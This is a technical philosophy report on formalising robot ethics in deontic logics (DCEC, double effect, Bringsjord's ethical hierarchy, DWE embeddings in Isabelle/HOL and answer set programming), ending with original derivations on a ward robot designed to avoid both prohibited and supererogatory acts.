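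The contradiction is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the robot could prove that *every* action is permissible. Conflicting information has the same effect. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) consider an artificial agent that has to solve an ethical problem using reports from other agents, and ask how it should weigh those reports.

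Another difficulty is speed. Bringsjord and colleagues estimated that a code and its background facts would come to no more than four million formulas, and thought provers could already handle that many fast enough. The search must also be guaranteed to end. Murakami had shown that Horty's logic is decidable, meaning that some procedure always settles whether a formula is a theorem, but the 2005 implementation came with no proof that its own search would always stop. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm for logics of this family, with a check for loops that ensures it always stops.

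The remaining difficulty is that the method needs an ethical code. If ethicists and engineers cannot state its principles in clear English, Bringsjord and colleagues recommend not deploying robots in life-or-death situations.

### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Even the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being, requires a richer language than the hospital example uses, because it covers all robots, all humans and everything that could injure them. The Rensselaer group later developed such a language, the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC). *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) describes one version.

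DCEC is a typed language, so each expression belongs to a sort, such as agent, moment, event, type of action or fluent. A fluent is a condition that can hold at one moment and not at another, such as the patient being awake. The formula *happens*(*e*, *t*) means that event *e* happens at *t*, and *Holds*(*f*, *t*) means that fluent *f* holds at *t*. The main operators for an agent *a* at time *t* are:

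| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **K**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* knows that φ |
| **B**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* believes that φ |
| **D**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* desires that φ |
| **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) | *a* intends that φ |
| **O**(*a*, *t*, φ, χ) | In situation φ, *a* is obligated to make χ true |

Other operators cover perception, communication and common knowledge. Because **O** relates an obligation to a situation, it can directly express what someone should do after breaking another duty. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim that this prevents the standard contradictions of SDL.

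In DCEC, the rules of inference, rather than possible worlds, fix what the operators mean. One rule connects duty with intention, and Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) state it in full in their lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*. If an agent believes that it is in situation φ, believes that it has a certain obligation in φ, and does have that obligation, then the agent knows that it intends to fulfil the obligation.

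A first-order prover that treats "knows" like any other predicate can derive a contradiction from consistent statements. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer. Moe is the owner, but the detective does not know that Moe is the killer. The prover will replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and conclude that the detective does know this. ShadowProver, the prover for DCEC, avoids this common mistake by replacing each formula about knowledge, belief or obligation with a single unanalysed symbol before it calls a first-order prover. It then restores the formulas, applies DCEC's rules for them and repeats the process.

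Full proof search is still slow, so the slides place DCEC inside a layered "ethical stack". A fast, shallow layer checks whether a situation needs ethical reasoning. If it does, another layer looks for a similar past case, and the system uses DCEC only if that search fails. The fast layer therefore has to recognise an ethical problem without using the logic.

### Encoding the doctrine of double effect

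The doctrine of double effect is a traditional principle about actions that have both good and bad effects. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's version, such an action is allowed if it meets five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden.
2. Its net benefit exceeds some positive threshold.
3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
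5. If there are bad effects, the agent would prefer a situation in which it did not have to act.

They formalise the first four. The fifth is about what the agent would prefer in other circumstances, and they leave it for later work.

The condition about means is the hardest of the four to formalise. To test whether one effect is a means to another, the system deletes every formula that mentions anything involved in the first effect. If the second effect then no longer occurs, the first was a means to it. For example, if a stone breaks a window, deleting the stone leaves the window intact, so throwing the stone was a means to breaking it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test becomes less intuitive when the same object appears in both effects. If someone hits the window with a bat, for example, the test deletes the window as well as the bat.

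The encoding was applied to two trolley problems. In both, a runaway trolley will kill two people unless the agent acts. In one, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the agent can push that person in front of the trolley. Each death has a value of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. If we count each death once, either action prevents two deaths and causes one, for a net benefit of 1.

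| | Switching the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the description | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking the condition about means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Allowed | Not allowed |

Checking the conditions about prohibition and intention took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. The verdicts differ only because of the condition about means. If we delete the person on the side track, switching the trolley still saves the other two, but if we delete the person the agent pushes, nothing stops the trolley.

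These verdicts match common judgements, but the test covers only two cases with fewer than 40 formulas each, whereas the 2006 paper allowed for four million. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also supply the duty to save the two people as a premise, and their method cannot handle uncertainty.

The encoding also relaxes the demand for a proof that the action is permissible. The first condition requires only that the system *cannot prove* the action to be forbidden, which is the rule that lets through whatever the authors of a code forgot. (The printed formula has a stray negation. It requires that the system cannot prove the action to be *permitted*, which contradicts the explanation beside it.)

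Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to use the encoding to check systems that do not use logic internally, but this requires knowing what the system intends. Suppose two self-driving cars each have to hit either a dog or a person, and both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Their behaviour is the same, but only the car without that intention satisfies the doctrine. A system therefore cannot be verified in this way if only its inputs and outputs are known.

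### Neither system can express supererogation

Horty's logic, as Bringsjord and colleagues use it, and this version of DCEC can both express that an action is obligatory, permissible or forbidden, but neither has an operator for supererogation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord informally require an action to be neutral or higher on Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy, a scale of kinds of action with levels above duty. Their formal condition requires only that the action not be forbidden.

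With a suitable code, a robot on the ward could prove that ignoring the greeting, answering it, and staying all night are each permissible. But it could not prove that staying goes beyond its duty, so its overseers could not give it a rule about acts beyond duty.

DCEC allows new operators if they come with rules of inference, so one could try to add DWE's operators by turning DWE's axioms into rules. The published grammar would have to change, though, because it allows **O** to apply only to an action's happening or not happening, and axiom A1 applies to obligations of the form OB(*p* → *q*). The trolley example already breaks this restriction, since its obligation is that two people never die.

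### Embedding DWE in a higher-order prover

A more direct method is to give a general-purpose prover the truth conditions of DWE. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak and Benzmüller, 2025) does this for other deontic logics to formalise parts of the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It uses the prover Isabelle/HOL, which works in higher-order logic, a language that can quantify over properties as well as individuals.

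The method treats a sentence as a property of worlds, namely the property of being a world where the sentence is true. An operator then turns one property into another. For DWE, we need a relation *A* for acceptability and a relation *R* for the ranking, where *R i j k* means that *k* is at least as good as *j* relative to *i*. The definitions copy the truth conditions:

| Sentence of DWE | Its truth at world *i* in higher-order logic |
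|---|---|
| ¬*p* | ¬(*p i*) |
| OB *p* | ∀*j*(*A i j* → *p j*) |
| PE *p* | ∃*j*(*A i j* & *p j*) |
| MI *p* | ∃*j*(*A i j* & ∀*k*(*R i k j* → *p k*)) |
| MA *p* | ∃*j*(*A i j* & ∀*k*(*R i j k* → *p k*)) |
| BC *p* | (PE *p*) *i* & (MI ¬*p*) *i* |

IN *p* also follows its truth condition. We then add DWE's conditions on acceptability and the ranking. A sentence is valid if it is true at every *i*. Because DWE is complete, every valid sentence has a proof from DWE's axioms.

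To answer such questions, Isabelle/HOL includes Sledgehammer, which searches for proofs, and Nitpick, which searches for countermodels. A user could give Sledgehammer the theorem BC *p* → ¬OB *p*. They could give Nitpick the false claim that nothing is both beyond the call and permissibly suboptimal, which a model with three worlds on three levels is enough to refute.

Lawniczak and Benzmüller's results suggest that this would work well for lists of prohibitions and for contrary-to-duty obligations. Both tools reasoned correctly about the law's list of prohibited practices with an existing embedding of SDL, and they handled contrary-to-duty obligations successfully in dyadic deontic logic, which has an operator for conditional obligation.

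Agency was difficult to handle. Lawniczak and Benzmüller embedded a logic of time, duty and action. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms, but Nitpick found no models, presumably because they are all infinite. They then added agents to dyadic deontic logic in two ways. Nitpick found models with at most two worlds for one version and only one world for the other.

DWE should be closer to the easy cases because it has no agency operator and the ward model has only eight worlds. But the 2025 experiments do not include DWE, so they give only indirect evidence. Adding an agency operator to DWE, to express duties that a robot must perform itself, could cause the same problems.

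### Translating the logic into answer set programming

Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming in which a program describes conditions and a solver finds the sets of facts that meet them, called answer sets. It has two kinds of negation. "not p" means there is no proof of *p*, while "-p" means *p* is definitely false. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) translates deontic operators into constraints, which discard unwanted answer sets.

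| Sentence | Constraint | Answer sets it discards |
|---|---|---|
| OB *p* | `:- not p.` | Those without *p* |
| IM *p* | `:- not -p.` | Those in which *p* is not definitely false |
| PE *p* | `:- -p.` | Those in which *p* is definitely false |

Gupta and colleagues argue that the axioms of SDL hold under this translation. They resolve Chisholm's paradox by letting an obligation lapse once it is violated. If Jones does not operate, the duty to operate disappears, and only the duty not to promise the operation remains. This avoids the contradiction, but SDL correctly preserves the violated obligation. If a ward robot fails to deliver the medicine, anyone reviewing the night's work needs to know that the robot had a duty to deliver it.

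The translation of permission is a more serious obstacle for a logic of supererogation. Staying all night is optional, so both PE *s* and PE ¬*s* are true. Under the same translation, PE *s* discards every answer set in which the robot definitely leaves, and PE ¬*s* discards every answer set in which it definitely stays. The only answer sets left are those that leave open whether the robot stays. This happens because a constraint applies to each answer set separately, while permission requires *p* to be true in at least one acceptable outcome.

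Gupta and colleagues consider a borrower who must return a car, where the least he can do is return it by noon with the battery charged. They represent this minimum as further obligations that apply once he returns the car, whereas in DWE the minimum can involve things that are not obligatory. They do not encode DWE or include an operator for supererogation.

DWE needs a different translation, in which the answer sets *are* the acceptable outcomes. For the ward, a program would generate the six acceptable outcomes and label each with its level. The operators then become questions about the whole collection:

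- OB *p*: is *p* true in every answer set?
- PE *p*: is *p* true in at least one?
- MI *p*: is *p* true in every answer set at the lowest level?
- BC *p*: is *p* true in at least one answer set, but in none at the lowest level?

The solver would identify which acts are supererogatory for a robot in its situation on the ward that night. It requires a finite list of outcomes and would not prove theorems about all models, as the higher-order embedding could. A designer could use Isabelle/HOL to check the logic in advance, and the robot could then use the solver to apply it during the shift.

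### Letting a machine choose the logic

All these methods require humans to choose a logic first. In 2011 the Dutch philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed that a robot could help choose by checking which theorems each logic yields. He called this field computational meta-ethics.

Lokhorst's design combines the deontic axioms that the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published in 1926 with seven different background logics, which disagree about what "if … then" means. For each combination, a theorem prover tries to derive four formulas while other programs look for countermodels. In our notation, the first three are undesirable and the last is desirable:

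- *p* → OB *p*: whatever happens is obligatory.
- OB *p* → *p*: whatever is obligatory happens.
- OB(*p* ∨ *q*) → (OB *p* ∨ OB *q*): a duty to do one of two things is always a duty to do a particular one.
- OB *p* → ¬OB ¬*p*: duties do not conflict, which is axiom D.

Only one background logic, KR, passed all four tests. Some results were hard to obtain by hand. For one logic, the prover took several hours to derive the first two formulas, in proofs about a hundred lines long.

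The same approach would suit logics of supererogation. Urmson's constraint, for example, requires a system to prove IN *p* → OP *p* but not OP *p* → IN *p*. With an embedding of DWE, Sledgehammer could search for a proof of the first formula and Nitpick for a countermodel to the second.

The machine can determine which theorems a system has, but humans still have to decide which theorems they want. Someone who believes that duties can conflict would move axiom D to the undesirable list. KR would then fail, and only R, a different logic, would pass. Both KR and R are undecidable, so for some formulas the search might never end. Lokhorst did not run into this with his four formulas, but he noted that it would be fatal for a robot in a hospital.

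## Bringsjord's ethical hierarchy for robots and persons

Bringsjord's group had given its robots logics that could express duty, permission and prohibition, but not acts beyond duty. Bringsjord presented a richer classification, the ethical hierarchy (EH), at a 2015 conference on robot ethics and published it as a book chapter in 2017. EH places both robots and humans on the same scale.

Bringsjord starts by asking whether robots can be more moral than humans. If morality consists only of obligations and prohibitions, the best possible agent never breaks a rule, and a robot might be more moral than most people simply by being more reliable. But many of us would hesitate to rank a robot that has never broken a rule above a nurse who was once late with a patient's medicine but also once risked her life for a patient. To compare the two, we need categories for actions that go beyond duty. Bringsjord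 concludes that at least the vast majority of current deontic logics are too weak to formalise moral behaviour in robots or people. This is true of SDL and the logics his own group had used, but DWE and Åqvist's system are exceptions.

### Seven categories

*Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents*, by Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce, gives the fullest openly available description of the hierarchy (EH). EH keeps the three traditional categories (forbidden, morally neutral and obligatory) and adds two kinds of supererogatory action and two kinds of suberogatory action. Bringsjord writes the supererogatory levels as *S*ᵘᵖ¹ and *S*ᵘᵖ². The ascending order from neutral is obligatory, *S*ᵘᵖ¹, *S*ᵘᵖ².

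His examples suggest how the two upper levels differ. Wishing a salesperson a nice day after buying a coffee and running into a burning building to save someone are both right but not obligatory, though only the rescue is heroic. A dangerous rescue by a human belongs in *S*ᵘᵖ², so courtesies presumably belong in *S*ᵘᵖ¹. DWE puts both under "beyond the call".

The suberogatory levels are harder to place. Bringsjord calls the actions in them evil, but for lack of space he leaves the examples to Chisholm, whose malicious informer is the obvious candidate. Suberogatory actions are not forbidden, so one would expect them to fall between the neutral and the forbidden on a scale from good to bad. But malicious informing seems much worse than keeping a borrowed pen, which is forbidden.

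A similar problem arises at the top of the hierarchy. If everything in *S*ᵘᵖ¹ is better than everything obligatory, wishing someone a nice day is better than saving a life when one has a duty to save it. Chisholm rejected Meinong's ranking of the classes because of cases like this. Bringsjord could reply that the levels measure an action's relation to duty, not its overall goodness. That seems the best reading of EH, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that an action's value determines its level.

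Bringsjord thinks that robots capable of suberogatory actions would very likely be useful in espionage, and he refers readers to a doctoral thesis about a lying machine. He and a co-author also want self-driving cars to always avoid "invidious" actions as well as forbidden ones. These views are compatible if the rule for cars need not apply to robot spies, but then the hierarchy does not determine which of its levels a machine may occupy.

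### A rescue by a robot

Bringsjord imagines a robot carrying out a rescue. He writes that the same act by a human would clearly belong in *S*ᵘᵖ², but he puts the robot's rescue in *S*ᵘᵖ¹. His reason is the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between access consciousness and phenomenal consciousness. An agent has access consciousness of something if the information is available to it for reasoning and controlling what it does. It has phenomenal consciousness if there is something it is like to be that agent, as there is something it is like to be afraid or in pain.

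The slides by Bringsjord and Giancola present Bringsjord's view that persons necessarily have phenomenal consciousness and that robots cannot be persons, and apply it to weakness of will. A weak-willed agent believes that it ought to do one thing, wants to do another that it knows to be incompatible with the first, and does what it wants because the desire overrides the belief. Later it believes that it should have done its duty. A badly designed robot could meet all these conditions, but the "overriding" would be purely mechanical, without the surge of emotion that people usually feel. So a robot can be weak-willed only in a reduced, "intellectual" sense. Presumably Bringsjord thinks that it can go beyond duty only in a reduced sense too.

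There are at least two ways to turn this into an argument about the rescue:

- **Loss.** A robot that feels nothing has no conscious life to lose, so it sacrifices less than a human who takes the same risk.
- **Courage.** A robot that feels no fear has none to overcome, so it deserves less credit.

These arguments give different results for a firefighter who is incapable of fear. She has as much to lose as anyone, so the argument from loss leaves her rescue in *S*ᵘᵖ², while the argument from courage moves it down. The argument from loss seems better, since it is odd to rank a rescue lower because of the rescuer's temperament. But it raises the question of why the robot's rescue is supererogatory at all, since on Wessels's account an act cannot be supererogatory if the agent loses nothing by it. Bringsjord can answer that *S*ᵘᵖ¹ does not require a sacrifice, because courtesies involve almost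 none either.

Two demonstrations in his laboratory make the role of sacrifice less clear. In both, a small self-driving car is about to run over Bert, the *Sesame Street* character. In one, a robot perched above the road dives in front of the car and sacrifices itself to save him. In the other, a second self-driving car knocks the first off course in a slight crash. The dive counts as supererogatory, while the crash only meets an obligation. Bert survives either way, so the difference must lie in what the rescuer gives up. But if a robot has no conscious life to lose, it is unclear why its destruction would be a sacrifice by the robot rather than just an expense for its owner.

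Applying Bringsjord's examples to the ward gives these results, for a human nurse and for the robot:

| Action | Done by a nurse | Done by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Not delivering the medicine | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Taking the left corridor | Neutral | Neutral |
| Delivering the medicine | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Answering the greeting | *S*ᵘᵖ¹ | *S*ᵘᵖ¹ |
| Staying all night | *S*ᵘᵖ² | *S*ᵘᵖ¹ |

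(Ignoring the greeting is suberogatory if it is bad, and otherwise neutral.)

If the reason about consciousness applies to everything robots do, no robot's act can belong to *S*ᵘᵖ². Answering a greeting and staying all night then fall on the same level, so for robots EH loses the distinction that its second level was meant to add. It also follows that a robot could do less wrong than any human but could never match a human hero.

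All of this assumes that robots lack phenomenal consciousness. The slides invite sceptics to treat the group's work as resting on that assumption. Someone who thinks a robot could be conscious can keep EH and put that robot's rescue in *S*ᵘᵖ², but would need a way to tell whether the robot is conscious, since a conscious and an unconscious robot might behave identically.

### Intrinsic value

Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself and not only because of what it leads to. Bringsjord follows Leibniz and Chisholm's later work in holding that the classification of actions rests on intrinsic value. In EH, intrinsic value is the penultimate ground of the classification, and God is the ultimate ground. According to Bringsjord, Chisholm and Leibniz consider a deontic logic incomplete unless it bases its treatment of action on a formal theory of intrinsic goodness and badness.

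"Incomplete" here means that a logic without a theory of value leaves out what makes an action obligatory or supererogatory. DWE is complete in the technical sense, but it takes the ranking of outcomes as given, even if someone ranks the acceptable outcomes on the ward in reverse. If the logic included the right theory of value, it could prove this person wrong.

Whether building a theory of value into the logic would be an improvement depends on what the logic is for. People who disagree about ethics can use DWE to work out what their views imply, whereas a logic with a built-in theory of value would be useful only to people who accepted that theory. This may not matter much for a robot, since its overseers have to choose an ethical code anyway and could put the theory of value in the code.

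To place actions on the scale, we would need both a theory of value and a principle that specifies how much good an agent is morally required to do. The theory of value would not be enough on its own, because two people can agree about how good every outcome on the ward is and still disagree about whether the robot may ignore the greeting. Bringsjord acknowledges that a full specification of EH needs a systematic treatment of intrinsic value, and that this qualifies his "rather optimistic" remarks about its logic.

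The theology is easier to detach. Bringsjord's example of supererogation in war is the American Rangers who fought at Pointe du Hoc in Normandy. He thinks defeating Hitler required such self-sacrifice, and notes that Leibniz would have found the pursuit of that victory senseless without God and an afterlife. Bringsjord leaves that claim aside, and an atheist can agree that the Rangers did more than their duty.

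### Law, Kant and utilitarianism

Bringsjord also uses EH to argue against designing robots around legal obligation. He grants that this emphasis is "not unwise at the moment" but considers it inadequate. The law mostly does not rank lawful acts, so a robot on the ward could obey every law and never answer a patient. Its legal code would give it no reason to answer or to stay.

Existing law may also fit new machines badly. The *Tallinn Manual*, written by international experts at the invitation of a NATO centre, covers how international law applies to cyber warfare. Bringsjord and a co-author have argued for a position at odds with it, because they consider cyber warfare utterly unlike earlier kinds of warfare. He does not think simple moral rules would do better. He calls Asimov's three laws of robotics incomplete and unacceptable, because a robot surgeon would routinely have to harm people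 to save them.

A hospital's lawyers could reply that the hospital has to guarantee what the law requires, and that anything more is optional. But they would then be using the distinction between duty and what lies beyond it, which Bringsjord wants a robot's logic to express.

He expects resistance from strict Kantians, whose theories he considers "obligation-myopic", but he postpones his answer to them. Elsewhere he defines a Kantian theory as one that makes an action obligatory when it follows from a fixed set of rules, whatever the consequences. Such a theory can permit the robot to stay all night, but it gives no reason to rank staying above leaving. A Kantian might instead say that we have a general duty to help others, with some freedom about when and how. Staying would then be one way of fulfilling that duty, much as Hansson said of calming a stranger in distress, and fewer actions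 would belong to the levels above duty.

Act utilitarianism leaves those levels empty, since it makes the action with the best consequences obligatory. Bringsjord and a co-author think this would be disastrous for self-driving cars. Millions of connected cars would constantly detect ways to do more good than taking their passengers where they want to go, and under utilitarianism they would have a duty to abandon the journey. With a category above duty, a car could treat most of that extra good as optional. Bringsjord would prefer to base the ethics of such cars on Leibniz and EH, but he leaves the defence of that proposal for later work.

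### How much of a logic there is

EH comes with a logic, L_EH. Bringsjord and colleagues list its main features:

- Besides "all" and "some", it has the quantifiers "few", "most" and "vast majority".
- It is an inductive logic, so its premises can support a conclusion without guaranteeing it.
- It includes third-order logic, in which relations can themselves stand in relations.
- It can quantify over formulas, which allows one to state that a particular human or machine belongs in a certain part of the hierarchy.

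The new quantifiers add expressive power, because no combination of "all" and "some" means "most". They might define the levels by how many people would do an act, so that perhaps most people would do a courtesy and few would do a heroic act. This is a guess, though Bringsjord wonders whether psychological research on blame could be extended to conventional attitudes towards both levels of supererogation. If the guess is right, the levels could shift with public behaviour. If most people came to sit up all night with frightened strangers, doing so would no longer be heroic, even though it did the patient just as much good. That would be hard to reconcile with the claim that the levels are based on intrinsic value.

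Bringsjord also thinks EH could be built from layers of quantifiers, like the arithmetical hierarchy in mathematical logic, which sorts sets of numbers by how often "some" and "all" alternate in their definitions. A set defined by "there is an *x* such that …" is on a lower level than one that needs "there is an *x* such that for every *y* …".

The inductive character of L_EH matters for robots that must prove an action permissible before they act. Suppose that most frightened patients want company and that this patient is frightened. The robot can reasonably conclude that she wants company, but she may prefer to be alone. Some inferences with quantifiers of this kind are certain, and Bringsjord corrects himself on this point in a note, where he observes that "at least *k* things are so" deductively implies "something is so".

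Third-order logic also has the drawback that, on its standard interpretation, no computer-checkable set of axioms and rules can prove all its valid sentences. L_EH could therefore have DWE's kind of completeness only under a weaker interpretation. It is also unclear where the hierarchy should place an agent whose acts vary in moral quality, such as someone who performs one heroic rescue but otherwise behaves badly.

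Bringsjord and colleagues mention one theorem of L_EH, that supererogatory actions are not obligatory and suberogatory actions are not forbidden. They give no axioms, semantics or proof with it, so the theorem is hard to assess. If L_EH defines the seven categories as mutually exclusive, the theorem is trivial. The corresponding result about "beyond the call" in DWE is not trivial, because it depends on an axiom about the minimum.

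Two levels of supererogation do not require so much machinery, because Åqvist's constants can already express them. With Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ for the ward's three acceptable levels, from best to worst, we could define:

- *p* is in *S*ᵘᵖ¹: ◇(Q₂ & *p*) & □(Q₃ → ¬*p*).
- *p* is in *S*ᵘᵖ²: ◇(Q₁ & *p*) & □((Q₂ ∨ Q₃) → ¬*p*).

Answering the greeting is in *S*ᵘᵖ¹, because it happens at Q₂ but never at Q₃. Staying all night is in *S*ᵘᵖ², because it happens only at Q₁. Nothing can be in both, everything beyond the call is in one or the other, and neither contains anything obligatory. These definitions depend only on how good the outcomes are, so they do not reproduce Bringsjord's verdict on the robot rescue. To get that verdict, we would have to add information about the agent's consciousness.

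Bringsjord also admits that EH takes no account of intelligence. He finds this omission hard to defend at both ends of the scale, near moral perfection and near the diabolical.

### What the group did next

No title from 2017 to 2022 on the publication list of Bringsjord's research group, the RAIR Lab (2022), mentions axioms for EH. Two related papers, one from 2018 on linking the theory of value to ethical principles in a deontic calculus and one first presented in 2017 on a formal model of "true self-sacrifice", might contain part of what is missing. But the version of DCEC in Bringsjord and Giancola's 2019 slides still has an operator for obligation and none for supererogation.

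The lack of such operators also limits what a robot could learn from others. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that building robots on formal logic is laborious, so they propose a shortcut. A robot that sees a well-behaved robot hold back from something could reason "If I were that robot, I would be obligated to refrain", and then refrain. They hope robots could also learn this way what is right but not obligatory. But with only an operator for obligation, a robot that watched another stay all night with a patient could not record that staying was good but optional. It could only conclude that it had a duty to stay too, or draw no moral conclusion.

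The lack of an operator for suberogatory actions also affects the test for the doctrine of double effect. If ignoring a patient's greeting is bad but not forbidden, it falls below neutral in EH. It therefore fails the first condition as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord explain it, but passes their formal version.

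## A robot barred from prohibited and supererogatory acts

Suppose the hospital wants a ward robot that does nothing prohibited and nothing supererogatory. A logic of moral action should be able to prove what such a robot must do and what it may still do. Bringsjord's group has come closest to asking for such proofs, but its requirements limit how badly a robot may act and set no upper limit on how well.

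### What Bringsjord's group has asked for

In 2006, Bringsjord and colleagues set two conditions: "Robots only take permissible actions" and "All relevant actions obligatory for robots are performed by them". A robot that delivers the medicine and then stays all night satisfies both.

The group's later work on the doctrine of double effect refers to the ethical hierarchy (EH). Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, propose software that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. For an action with good and bad effects, they "require that the action be neutral or above neutral" in EH, which rules out only forbidden and suberogatory acts. Both proofs in their simulations concern whether a shot is forbidden. The prover took less than a second to show that an attacker's gun must lock, and three seconds to show that a gun must *not* lock when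 killing the attacker would save four police officers.

Bringsjord and colleagues also mention "relevant theorems" in the chapter that introduced EH. They cite these to support a different claim, that their methods would work equally well for a machine that followed only the law.

The wording closest to a ban on supererogatory acts seems accidental. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) quote an earlier summary of the doctrine, in which an action is permissible only if "it is morally neutral". Taken literally, this would exclude both supererogatory and obligatory acts. Their own version of the condition, on the same page, is "morally neutral or above morally neutral".

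The rest of that paper favors allowing supererogatory acts. Govindarajulu and colleagues want a reasoner that can find "the most ethical action in a given situation". They also relax the doctrine to allow self-sacrifice, so that an agent may use a bad effect as a means if it knows that the effect will fall only on itself. The group's requirements for self-driving cars include performing supererogatory acts when appropriate.

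None of these statements requires theorems about a robot that must avoid supererogatory acts. Proving such theorems is still a useful test of a logic, because the logic must be able to express duty, what lies beyond duty, and a restriction that is not itself a moral duty. The derivations below were worked out for this report and do not come from a published source.

### Why the ban cannot be a moral duty

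The obvious way to write the ban is to make it obligatory not to do anything beyond the call:

BC *p* → OB ¬*p*.

This principle is inconsistent with DWE if anything is beyond the call. In DWE, BC *p* implies PE *p*, and PE *p* means ¬OB ¬*p*, so refraining from *p* is not obligatory, but the principle makes it obligatory. On the ward BC *s* is true, so adding the principle to the robot's code produces a contradiction, from which the robot could prove that every action is permissible.

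Keeping the principle and changing the model instead would require putting all the acceptable outcomes on one level, if the principle has to hold whatever *p* stands for. To see why, suppose that an acceptable outcome *k* ranks above another, *j*, and let *p* be true in exactly the acceptable outcomes that rank above *j*. Then *p* is permissible, because it is true at *k*, and the minimum excludes it, because it is false at *j* and everywhere below. So *p* is beyond the call.

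With only one acceptable level, DWE has no more distinctions than SDL. On the ward, we would have to rank spending a night at the bedside no higher than ignoring the patient, or else say that staying the night and answering politely are both wrong. The principle therefore implies that there are no supererogatory acts for the robot to avoid.

Changing the definition of supererogation does not help if the new definition still implies that supererogatory acts are permissible. Chisholm's 1963 definition, Åqvist's, Hansson's and the classical one based on praise all imply this.

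### A separate design obligation

A robot's design can forbid supererogatory acts without implying that they are wrong, just as a hospital can forbid its nurses to lend patients money without implying that lending money is wrong. We therefore need a separate operator for design requirements. Let DR *p* mean "the robot's design requires that *p*". We add to the model a set of outcomes that comply with the design, and DR *p* is true when *p* is true in all of them.

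DR then obeys axiom K and the rule of necessitation. It also obeys D, provided that at least one outcome complies. The ban consists of two principles:

- IM *p* → DR ¬*p*. The design excludes whatever is prohibited.
- BC *p* → DR ¬*p*. The design excludes whatever is beyond the call.

On the ward, BC *s* now gives DR ¬*s*, which is compatible with PE *s*. A robot that stays all night violates its design but does nothing wrong, while one that fails to deliver the medicine also violates its duty.

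Together the two principles are equivalent to a single one:

MI *p* → DR *p*.

In words, the design requires whatever the minimum involves. This follows from the ban. If MI *p* is true, the minimum excludes ¬*p*, so ¬*p* is beyond the call if it is permissible and prohibited if it is not. The ban makes the design exclude ¬*p* in both cases, so DR *p* is true. Conversely, the minimum excludes everything prohibited (by A2) and everything beyond the call (by definition), so a design that requires whatever the minimum involves excludes both.

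A robot barred from both prohibited and supererogatory acts has to do exactly the minimum, because anything less is prohibited. The designer may have intended only to set an upper limit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an agent has a duty to contact someone, and phoning and stopping by are both supererogatory. Under the ban, the agent has to send an email, although the duty was only to make contact somehow.

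Two features of BC are awkward but harmless here. In DWE, *not* emailing counts as beyond the call, but excluding it correctly requires the agent to email. Doing either something heroic or something prohibited also counts as beyond the call, but a design that excludes each of these separately already excludes the disjunction.

### Down to the lowest level

We can say exactly which outcomes comply with the design, and not only which sentences it requires, if two further conditions hold. There must be finitely many outcomes, and for each outcome the language must have a sentence that is true only there. We call that sentence the outcome's description.

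1. Take any unacceptable outcome. Its description is true in no acceptable outcome, so it is prohibited, and the design excludes it.
2. Take an acceptable outcome above the lowest acceptable level. Its description is permissible but false throughout the lowest level, so it is beyond the call, and the design excludes it.
3. Take an outcome on the lowest acceptable level. Any sentence that is true there is permissible, and the minimum does not exclude it, so the ban leaves the outcome open.

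The ban therefore limits the robot to outcomes on the lowest acceptable level. If the design contains no other requirements, every outcome on that level complies with it, and DR *p* is true exactly when MI *p* is true. A prover that can handle DWE then needs no new operator for the ban. If the designer adds another requirement, such as always taking the left corridor (*l*), DR *l* is true but MI *l* is not.

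The ward has eight outcomes, each described by *d*, *g*, *s* and *l*. The ban leaves only the two at level 1. The robot has to deliver the medicine, ignore the greeting and leave, and can choose only between the corridors. The proof about the greeting is that the minimum involves ¬*g*, so DR ¬*g*.

The condition about descriptions matters in practice. Suppose the robot's language contains only *d* and *l*. It cannot then express any difference between levels 1, 2 and 3. No sentence in the language is beyond the call, so the ban requires only delivery, and the robot could stay all night without breaking any rule that its code can state. (We don't need a description of every outcome, though. One sentence that is true throughout the lowest acceptable level and nowhere else would be enough, and on the ward *d* & ¬*g* is such a sentence.)

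Replacing BC with McNamara's stronger operators does not change the result for the greeting, because these operators differ from BC only for sentences that are true in more than one outcome, and the proof uses descriptions of single outcomes.

A designer who wants to prevent heroism but keep courtesy could ban only the higher level of supererogation, *S*ᵘᵖ². When *S*ᵘᵖ¹ and *S*ᵘᵖ² are defined in terms of Åqvist's constants, this ban leaves Åqvist's levels 1 and 2 open. It does not work with Bringsjord's own classification, which puts a heroic rescue by a robot in *S*ᵘᵖ¹ because of his beliefs about consciousness. If that reason applies to everything robots do, a ban on *S*ᵘᵖ² would exclude nothing.

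### When no outcome complies

The result depends on there being a lowest acceptable level. In the earlier example, the robot must wait with the patient but may keep the wait as short as it likes, so no wait is the shortest acceptable one. Not waiting is prohibited and every wait is supererogatory, so the ban excludes everything the robot could do.

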